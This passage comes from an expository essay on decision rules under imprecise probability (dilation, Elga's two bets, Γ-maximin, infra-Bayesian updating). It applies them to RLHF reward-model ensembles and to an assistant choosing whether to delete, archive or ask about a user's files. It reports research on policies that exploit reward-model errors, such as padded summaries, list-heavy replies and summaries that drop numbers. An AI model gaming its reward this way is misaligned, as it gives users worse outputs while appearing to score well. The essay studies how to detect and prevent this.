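### Dilation

Seeing the result of the coin toss widens the range of values that the developer has to consider, an effect called dilation. Before the toss, D is worth 0.5 under every weighting. Afterwards, its value ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 depending on the weighting, whichever way the coin fell.

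The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains dilation with a puzzle by Roger White. An observer knows nothing about whether a claim X is true. White knows, and he writes the true one of X and its negation on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, hiding which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with X showing. If X is true, the coin landed heads, and if X is false, it landed tails. The probability of heads was one half, but now it equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have been just as wide if the negation of X had come up.

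White objects that the observer knows all this in advance. According to the reflection principle, people's present opinions should match what they expect to think later, so the observer should have had the wide range before the toss.

One reply is that each probability function in the set does satisfy the principle. A developer with w₁ = 0.75 values the selected policy at 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails, which average to the original 0.5. Only the range is the same after both results, since the weighting that gives the selected policy its highest value after heads gives it its lowest after tails. The encyclopedia compares this to a group whose members all start at one half and then disagree, without any of them being unreasonable, because they had different opinions about X.

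This defends the way the set changes, but it doesn't help a developer who uses Γ-maximin. That rule depends only on the lowest value in the range, which falls to 0.25 after either result.

Evidence about which model is right can narrow the range instead. Suppose new human judgements are four times as probable under model 1 as under model 2, and the developer updates each weighting by Bayes's rule. The range for w₁ narrows from 0.25–0.75 to about 0.57–0.92, and the developer then chooses A under all three rules.

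But if W contains every weighting, no amount of such evidence narrows it. A weighting that gives model 1 no weight still gives it none after updating, and the range of w₁ still runs from 0 to 1. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. A developer who includes every weighting to protect against the worst model therefore can't use this method to learn which model is right. Walley's answer is to start from a set that is almost as wide. If w₁ can be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, evidence that is 1,000 times as probable under model 1 raises the lower limit to about 0.91.

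### Elga's two bets

A sequence of choices can also cause trouble when nobody learns anything between them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Suppose the bets concern rain tomorrow, which this person gives a probability between 10% and 80%.

| Bet | Rain | No rain | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
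|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bet | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Wet bet | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The dry bet is attractive at probabilities below 60% and the wet bet at probabilities above 40%, so anyone with a precise probability takes at least one of them. With the wide range, E-admissibility and Maximality permit refusing each bet when it comes up, so the person may end up with nothing, although accepting both bets was certain to pay $5. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

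Suppose a policy update adds detail to a system's answers, which gains 0.15 under model 1 and loses 0.10 under model 2. The next update adds referrals and has the opposite effects, so the two together gain 0.05 under both models. If the weight on model 1, w₁, can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the expected value of each update alone ranges from −0.0375 to 0.0875. A team that judges each update separately and keeps the current system unless every weighting favours a change will refuse both, and it could keep refusing such pairs for years.

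Reviewing the two updates together solves the problem, because accepting both is better than refusing both under every weighting. But a team often has to decide on one update before anyone has written the next.

Knowing which updates are coming does not help if the team still judges each one by a permissive rule when it arrives. These rules depend only on the differences between options. The second update makes the same difference whether or not the team accepted the first, so the rules permit refusing the second in either case.

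Γ-maximin gives a different result, because under this rule the choice about the second update depends on whether the team accepted the first. If it did, accepting the second raises its floor from −0.0375 to 0.05, but if it refused the first, accepting the second lowers its floor from 0 to −0.0375. A team that looks ahead accepts both updates, because accepting the first leads to a certain gain of 0.05 and refusing it leads to 0.

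Elga originally claimed that worst-case rules permit refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdraws that claim for a chooser who plans ahead in this way, and credits Seidenfeld, Sahlin and Weirich with the correction. He adds that these rules sometimes require paying to avoid relevant information, so they pass his test but fail Seidenfeld's.

### Plans and options already passed up

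Elga considers several ways to keep imprecise probabilities while ruling out refusing both bets. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45. He objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is also too vague to support an exact price.

Another proposal is that acting narrows a person's range of probabilities. Refusing the dry bet would narrow the probability of rain to between 60% and 80%, and the person would then have to accept the wet bet. But choosing a bet is not evidence about the weather. In Elga's example, someone could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, and the proposal implies that putting on the poncho would require them to become confident of rain. Similarly, a team's refusal of an update is not evidence about which reward model is right.

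A more promising proposal is that people's beliefs stay the same but they must keep to a plan. Anyone who refuses the dry bet must also plan to accept the wet one, and then accept it. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the dry bet and is now considering the wet one. In the other, she is considering the wet bet but was never offered the dry one. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing the wet bet. Elga argues that she therefore cannot be rationally required to accept it in the first situation but free to refuse it in the second. He raises the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets is not.

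Defenders of "resolute choice" disagree with Elga and hold that rational people sometimes have to follow a plan even when departing from it would serve them just as well. Levi accepts that someone may refuse both bets. He thinks requiring people to use the same probabilities in every decision would make their judgements too rigid.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably. According to the encyclopedia, they consider rules that merely permit refusing both bets legitimate. They also point out that Elga's argument, if valid, would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too much to conclude from a pair of bets.

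The objection about Sally has less force against a developer who designs a whole review process, because the developer can judge the process by the combined results of its decisions. A process that remembers past refusals guarantees a better combined result than one that does not. But two teams with identical systems and identical choices may then have to decide differently because of what they refused last year.

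One simple way to use memory is to ban any result that is worse, under every weighting, than something the team has already passed up. By refusing the first update, the team passed up a guaranteed gain of 0.05. Refusing the second would leave it with 0, so it has to accept. The ban also prevents a harmful sequence of swaps. Suppose a system runs a slightly improved version of A, which scores (1.01, 0.01). The permissive rules allow a swap to B and then a swap from B to the original A, which is worse than the starting policy under both models. The ban blocks the second swap because the team has already given up the improved version.

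Petersen develops a rule for dynamic choice in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* by adapting Strong Maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong Maximality first removes every option that is worse than some other option, then any remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one. Petersen claims to prove that the adapted rule makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable, which includes being unexploitable.

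When preferences come from a set of weightings, the second step removes nothing new. If two policies have equal value under every weighting, any policy that beats one of them under every weighting also beats the other. Applying the rule to plans instead of single moves does help in this setting.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that such an agent picks one plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. The commenter is interested in AI systems that have no preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button, and doubts that the rule preserves this lack of preference. For a developer who only wants consistent updates, settling on a plan early is less of a problem, much like settling on one strategy for many menus.

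### Which rules allow dynamic programming

Listing complete plans becomes impossible when there are many decisions. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards from the last decision and discarding inferior continuations at each point. This is safe only if no good plan contains a continuation that the choice rule would discard.

E-admissibility meets this condition. Suppose a plan is best under a weighting w, and w gives some situation a positive probability of arising. The rest of the plan from that situation must also be best under w after updating, because otherwise a better continuation would improve the whole plan.

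Maximality also meets this requirement if every weighting gives each situation some chance of arising. Then, if one continuation beats another under every updated weighting, replacing the worse one with the better one improves the whole plan under every original weighting.

The developer still has to test the combined plans after each backward step. In Elga's example, refusing either update survives when considered alone, but comparing complete plans eliminates the plan of refusing both. The method must also carry forward a set of continuations instead of a single best one, and these sets can become very large, as in the earlier example with 1,048,576 undominated policies.

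Γ-maximin fails the condition. In Seidenfeld's example, the plan with the highest minimum expected value is to give up 0.35 to look at the coin and then deploy the selected policy. Working backwards, Γ-maximin discards the selected policy in favour of C, so that plan is never compared with the others.

A developer can make dynamic programming work for Γ-maximin by enlarging the set so that the worst-case weighting can differ between situations. Robust Markov decision processes, which plan for the worst case over uncertain rewards or transitions, commonly make this kind of assumption. In the coin example, it lowers D's floor to 0.25 even before the toss, as taking the minimum for each output does. Γ-maximin would then pick C under both offers and accept the discount, so its choices would be consistent, but D would no longer serve as a hedge.

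### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original set and the worst-case rule but changes what an agent does with new information. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include an exact description of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version simple enough to run.

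Each member of the set has a probability function μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a return function f the value

λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent applies Γ-maximin to these values. Before any observation in the coin example, λ is 1 and b is 0, so they are ordinary expected values.

When the agent observes something, let L equal 1 for the histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The update is

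(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]),

where g is the return of each history. Ordinary updating throws away the histories that did not happen. This rule adds what the agent would have earned in them to the offset. A final step rescales every value in the same way, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the developer plans to deploy A after heads and B after tails, and the coin lands heads. B would have earned 1 − w₁ after tails, which had a probability of one half, so the offset is 0.5(1 − w₁). Leaving out the price, the choice after heads is as follows:

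| Policy after heads | Value before rescaling | Lowest value | Lowest value after ordinary updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5w₁ + 0.5(1 − w₁) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 + 0.5(1 − w₁) | 0.325 | 0.4 |

The developer now keeps to the plan and deploys A. The offer that includes the information is therefore worth 0.15 in advance, and the developer accepts it.

The offset depends on what the developer would have done after tails. If the plan was to deploy C after both results, the offset is 0.2, and after heads C beats A, 0.4 to 0.325. The update keeps the developer following a good plan once they have chosen one, but they still have to find that plan by comparing complete plans at the start.

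Sally's case is also a problem for this method. After heads, the developer deploys A partly because B would have done well under model 2 if the coin had landed tails. That doesn't help users who receive A's answers when model 2 is right. Someone who cares only about what can still happen has a reason to switch to C.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on small problems in which it repeatedly chooses between two options. They first gave it a single member instead of a set, so it had no worst case to consider. Its behaviour on four problems exactly matched that of a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

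In the next test, the chance that option 1 gave a reward of 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7, and for option 2 it was between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances could change at every step, perhaps under an opponent's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose option 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so however often option 1 gave more, because past results don't reliably predict the next step. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each chance was at a particular end of its range, so some chose option 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen option 2.

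They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1. Leaving the $1 is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. This case violates act-state independence because the policy affects what the opaque box contains. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test didn't involve learning or a worst case.

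In the most informative experiment, one option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better option was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which option was better, but not to whether the world was "safe" or "risky". The Bayesian agents shown always chose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret in the table is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is safe or risky and which option is better.

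| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which makes a Bayesian agent explore by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

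Caution led to high regret in the mostly safe setting. The better option there is worth 0.4 more per choice, so a median regret of 39.6 equals the regret from choosing the worse option 99 times.

The Bayesian agent's failure also depends on how extreme its prior was. The regrets in risky worlds are consistent with an expected loss of 9.6 each time the agent chose the trapped option, compared with a gain of 0.4 in safe worlds. A Bayesian agent that knew which option gave more reward would avoid the trapped one once the probability of a risky world exceeded 4%. The experiment tested only priors of 1% and 99%, and most cautious developers would choose one in between.

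The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several dependent steps to future work. In the problems tested, an action never changes which options are available later. The experiments therefore support the worst-case rule in a few risky settings, but they do not test whether the new updating rule keeps long plans consistent. The agent also knew the reward and was uncertain about its environment, so the experiments do not show how the method would handle a set of disagreeing reward models.

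## Conservative training with several reward models

Experiments support training against several reward models instead of one, but give weaker support to using the lowest score. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) can stop a policy from exploiting an error that only some of the models make, but it cannot correct an error they all share. Averaging the scores often works as well or better. The experiments below all take the minimum separately for each response or each token (a word or part of a word), so they do not directly test Γ-maximin over whole policies.

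### A model in place of human judges

To detect overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good a system's outputs really are, and paying people to judge outputs throughout training is expensive. Many studies therefore use a design that Coste and colleagues credit to Gao, Schulman and Hilton:

1. A large reward model, the "gold" model, stands in for human preference.
2. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels.
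3. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxies and track its score under the gold model.

If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy has overoptimised.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and a policy with 1.4 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons or more, so in one version of the data the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Ensembles usually contained five proxies trained on the same data. These differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the data.

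The design has two weaknesses. A gold model's judgments are more consistent than people's, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. And if the gold model and the proxies all overrate long answers, the gold score will not reveal the problem.

### Results from the first ensembles

Coste and colleagues compared a single proxy reward model with three ways of combining the scores of five: the mean, WCO, and a variance-penalised score. The penalised score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores. In the earlier example, where four models score an output at 0.2 and a faulty fifth scores it at 5, the mean is 1.16 and the variance is about 3.69. With λ = 0.5, the penalised score is about −0.68, which is lower than any of the five scores.

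They optimised against these scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, and they used values of n up to 12,500. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy itself in small steps, and they ran it for 3,000 steps.

Best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies did not overoptimise WCO or the variance-penalised score, with or without flipped labels. It did overoptimise the mean score when a quarter of the labels were flipped. But all three ways of combining the proxies beat a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the gain therefore came from using five models, and conservative scoring mattered most when the labels were noisy.

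Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, WCO and the variance-penalised score reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, 20 times as large, which reduced performance significantly.

Optimising the mean was less safe, apparently because the policy found responses that some proxies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times while PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

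Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member usually helped little. The gains persisted when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a "pretrain" ensemble start from separately pretrained language models, while members of a "finetune" ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in their later training on human judgements.

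Separate pretraining explains part of the disagreement described earlier. On a task of summarising online posts, two of the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) agreed on the best of 16 responses about 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model, and 40% if they did not.

This variety helped in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the trained policies with a larger reward model that played no part in training. With 770-million-parameter reward models on the summarisation task, relaxing the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 had these effects on the larger model's score:

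| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of a finetune ensemble | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 1.85 | 2.04 |

The extra freedom improved summaries only with the pretrain ensemble. Even that ensemble's score fell, from −0.34 to −0.82, when the reward models were the smallest (220 million parameters).

These figures may be too favourable, because the larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the others. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses. Its judgements showed more overoptimisation.

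Some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the human data were lists, but after training against a pretrain ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward models measured factual accuracy instead, the policy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers.

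Eisenstein and colleagues measured these changes with the mean as the combined score, but the minimum could not have corrected an error that all five models make either. Suppose a padded summary is worth 0.2 and the models score it at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Its lowest score is 0.8, so under WCO it beats a summary that is worth 0.7 and that every model scores correctly. The variance penalty doesn't help either, because the variance of the five scores is only 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the penalised score is 0.99.

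According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation pushes the policy.

Coste and colleagues may also have got better results because of the type of label error. They flipped labels at random, which favours no particular style of answer, whereas human judgements can favour one. In the summarisation data, for example, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every model could learn that preference and apply it to summaries far longer than any in the data.

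### What the minimum costs

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat an ordinary response from the starting model, as judged by the larger reward model. The ensembles are pretrain ensembles, and n is 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The third method subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean.

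| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

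The minimum beat a single model in every row, but it beat the mean only in the first, where the reward models were least accurate. In a finetune ensemble of the smallest dialogue models, the minimum scored 72.5%, slightly below the single model's 72.7%. Eisenstein and colleagues give no corresponding figures for the minimum in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its starting point and caution might help more.

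One disadvantage of taking the minimum score is that it can be noisier than the mean. If five models make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the error to about 45% of a single model's, while taking the minimum cuts it only to about 67%. The minimum also lowers every score, but by the same expected amount, so this does not affect the ranking. The extra noise makes the minimum worse at telling two similar responses apart. This disadvantage can be worth accepting if one model sometimes makes a very large error in a response's favour, because averaging would leave part of that error in the score used to train the policy.

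### Cheaper ensembles

Running five complete reward models takes a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead trained one model with three output heads and took the lowest of the three scores. They used a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters and a policy and proxies with 1.3 billion each, and ran PPO for 15 passes through the data. A policy trained on a single proxy overoptimised. The three-headed model did about as well as three separate models and needed only one pass of reward training, rather than the three passes each separate model needed.

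Ahmed and colleagues limited the ensemble to three members because, they say, earlier work found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four. The main comparison by Ahmed and colleagues also has no policy trained on the mean of the three heads, so it does not show whether taking the minimum helped beyond using several heads.

Developers have other ways to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains a small set of additional weights, so several reward models can share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The resulting model takes little compute to run, but it gives only one score per response, so developers can't measure disagreement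 or take a minimum. All these methods start from a shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with this shared starting point were less varied.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Dai and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models. They used a gold model based on Llama 3 8B to label 30,000 examples, trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and used Alpaca-7B as the policy. Two of their five baselines, WCO and a variance-penalised score, each used an ensemble of four reward models. The others were plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and a method that keeps the proxy reward below a threshold.

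Most of the baselines still overoptimised. Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' weakness to responses unlike those in the reward models' training data, because all the models may overrate such responses together. To test this explanation, they sorted the responses produced during reinforcement learning by whether the training data made every token plausible in its context. A proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.91% of the time when every token was plausible, but only 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when the responses contained implausible tokens.

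Their own method targets those tokens directly. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data, and reinforcement learning assigns the lowest possible value to any token that this prediction rules out. The method leaves the immediate reward for other tokens unchanged, whereas WCO can lower the score of a familiar response because one model rates it poorly. With all three proxy sizes, the gold score kept rising and ended higher than under any baseline.

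This is evidence against relying on WCO alone, though Dai and colleagues were testing the ensembles as competitors to their own method. The result also depends on the gold model. Their method assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, and it would not correct a preference for long answers already present in the human comparisons.

Miao and colleagues penalise a response for its distance from the starting model's responses, and they found that this distance can also be used to detect overoptimisation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, far from the starting model's responses. Developers can therefore track the share of responses whose distance would have a probability below, say, 1% under the starting model, and stop training when that share climbs. This method can detect a response that every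 reward model rates highly, which a measure of disagreement would miss.

### Worst-case direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, can also overoptimise. In experiments by Barla and colleagues, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. Stopping when the error on held-out comparisons was lowest did not solve the problem, because other stopping points gave better policies.

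Their alternative is the method described earlier, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), which splits the data among several policies. In a simplified form that leaves out their adjustment for the reference, the combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it. Suppose two members assign these probabilities to three responses:

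| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

The second response becomes the most likely, although neither member ranks it first. This resembles the choice of C in the medication example.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so Barla and colleagues sample from the combined policy by drawing a response from one member and sometimes rejecting it. The probability of accepting it is the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability given by the member it was drawn from. In this example, they would accept 70% of draws, because the minima sum to 0.7. The acceptance rate falls towards zero as responses get longer and members train for longer.

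For most of their large experiments, they therefore take the minimum at each token. This is faster but more pessimistic than taking the minimum over the whole response. If one member gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both give the whole response a probability of 0.09. Multiplying the token minima gives 0.01.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and an 805-prompt benchmark, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each method's best training pass beat the starting model. The two rival methods are also designed to avoid overoptimisation, but their guarantees require knowing how the responses in the data were produced.

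| Starting model | PEPO, per token | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO's win rate stabilised instead of dropping once the ensemble had three members for Llama or two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members made the results worse for the smaller models because each member learned from less data. Coste and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training every proxy on the full dataset.

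The method that worked in practice differs from the theory in how many reward models it uses and how it takes their minimum. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, the main theorem calls for 32 reward models, but in an experiment on a problem of that size, training was fastest with three. Taking the strict minimum over whole responses was also impractical, because one evaluation took about 80 hours on an A100 processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the token version.

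Barla and colleagues also tried replacing the minimum with the members' mean probability minus η times the standard deviation. This raised the acceptance rate to about 80% and cut the evaluation to around four hours. Their guarantee requires η to be √(N − 1) for N members, or about 1.41 for three, but a value such as 0.1 worked better. With this milder rule, whole-response sampling achieved a higher win rate than the token version after one pass of training on Llama. A modest penalty for disagreement was therefore more useful than taking the minimum. The published comparisons do not show how PEPO would perform against a plain average of the same members.

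### A formula that connects the scoring rules

The mean, the variance-penalised score and WCO look like separate recipes, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal probability. An opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

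R_eff = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low scores. Substituting the definition of Q* into the KL divergence gives, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p) = β·KL(Q, Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The opponent therefore chooses Q*, which leaves

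R_eff = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Suppose two equally weighted models score a response at 1 and 0, as they do for policy A in the medication example, and β = 0.5. Then exp(−r/β) is about 0.135 for the first score and 1 for the second. Their average is 0.568, and its natural logarithm is −0.566. Multiplying by −β gives an effective reward of about 0.28. The opponent raises the probability of the low score from 50% to 88%.

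If β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to change p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. If β is close to 0, changing p costs almost nothing, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. The variance-penalised score comes from an approximation that keeps only the first two terms of a series expansion:

R_eff ≈ mean − variance/(2β).

The approximation is exact when p is a normal distribution. For the scores 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25, and the table compares the results:

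| β | Mean | Effective reward | Variance-penalised score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The approximation is accurate when β is large but falls far below the minimum when β is small. It is also sensitive to how the developer estimates the variance. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of models, a common correction for small samples. With only two models, this doubles the variance to 0.5 and lowers the score at β = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0. They still recommend the approximation for the small ensembles that developers typically use, because a few models provide little information about the finer shape of p.

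The choice of β can change which policy ranks first. C scores 0.4 under both models, so its effective reward is 0.4 for every β. The effective rewards of A and B are both below 0.4 when β is less than about 1.2 and above 0.4 when β is greater. As under WCO, hedging does not help the mixed policy D.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the opponent as for the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers don't have to tune a separate coefficient. This could make training much more conservative than in the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues. With their KL weight of 0.01, the formula gives a variance coefficient of 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, but they report using 0.1. The exact effective reward of five equally weighted models would be at most 0.01 × log 5, or about 0.016, above the minimum, so the formula would be nearly equivalent to WCO. Hahami and colleagues say that the two values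 of β can differ, and that a freely tuned coefficient may be compensating for poor estimates of uncertainty. They do not test the formula in training.

No value of β removes an error that all the reward models share. The effective reward always lies between the lowest score and the mean, so it is too high whenever every model overrates a response.

### Why E-admissibility and Maximality do not supply an objective

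None of these experiments trains a policy with E-admissibility or Maximality. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response so that the algorithm can make high-scoring responses more likely. If a permissive rule like these allows both response A and response B, it provides no basis for making one more likely than the other.

E-admissibility and Maximality can each permit several policies, so a developer who bases a training procedure on either rule has to add a further choice. For E-admissibility, the simplest option is to choose one weighting from W and train for the policy that does best under it, which is E-admissible by definition. Training on the mean of several reward models already does this if W contains the equal weighting and the KL penalty counts equally under every model. But the developer's choice of weighting then determines the policy, and E-admissibility would also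 have permitted the best policy under any other weighting in W.

Maximality suggests accepting an update to the policy only if it raises the expected reward under every weighting in W. If training starts from C in the medication example, such updates can replace short answers with a suitable mixture of full details and referrals until no short answers are left. The final share of full details could be anywhere between 30% and 70%, depending on which permitted updates the algorithm happens to make.

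If training starts from A, the test allows no change, because any move towards B or C lowers the expected reward when w₁ is 0.75. The system keeps A's floor of 0.25, even though D has a floor of 0.5. To reach D from either starting point, the developer would need another criterion for choosing among maximal policies, such as the highest floor, which is the Γ-maximin criterion.

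## Conservative deployment

A trained system still has to choose individual actions while people are using it. Some cannot be undone, but the system can often wait or ask the user before acting.

### Deleting, archiving or asking

Suppose a user tells an assistant to free up disk space, and the assistant finds a folder of old project files. Two reward models fit the evidence. Model 1 mainly rewards freeing space, while model 2 heavily penalises losing anything the user might need. W contains every weighting of the two.

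| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest value | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility and Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 | −5 | −5 | Reject | Permit |
| Archive | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Permit | Permit |
| Ask the user | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Reject | Reject |

Γ-maximin selects archiving the files. E-admissibility and Maximality also permit deleting them, because deletion scores highest under model 1. They would permit deletion however low its score under model 2, even at −5,000. Both rules exclude asking, because archiving scores higher under both models.

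The permissive rules therefore don't prevent an action that is disastrous under one candidate reward model. If the assistant chose at random between the two permitted actions, its average reward under model 2 would be −2.25.

One remedy is to limit the weights. Deletion ranks first only when w₁ is at least about 0.948, so capping w₁ at 0.75 makes all three rules select archiving. But the cap's effect depends on the units of the scores. If model 2's scores were a tenth as large, deletion would rank first once w₁ reached about 0.647, and the permissive rules would allow it again under the same cap.

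Another remedy is Levi's second tier, which picks the permitted action with the highest floor. It selects archiving, but this choice depends on where each model's zero lies. Subtracting 6 from all of model 1's scores changes the floors to −5.1 for deletion and −5.4 for archiving, so the second tier and Γ-maximin both select deletion. A veto on any action that some model scores below, say, −1 also depends on the zero, which comparisons between responses do not determine.

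### Bewley's inertia rule

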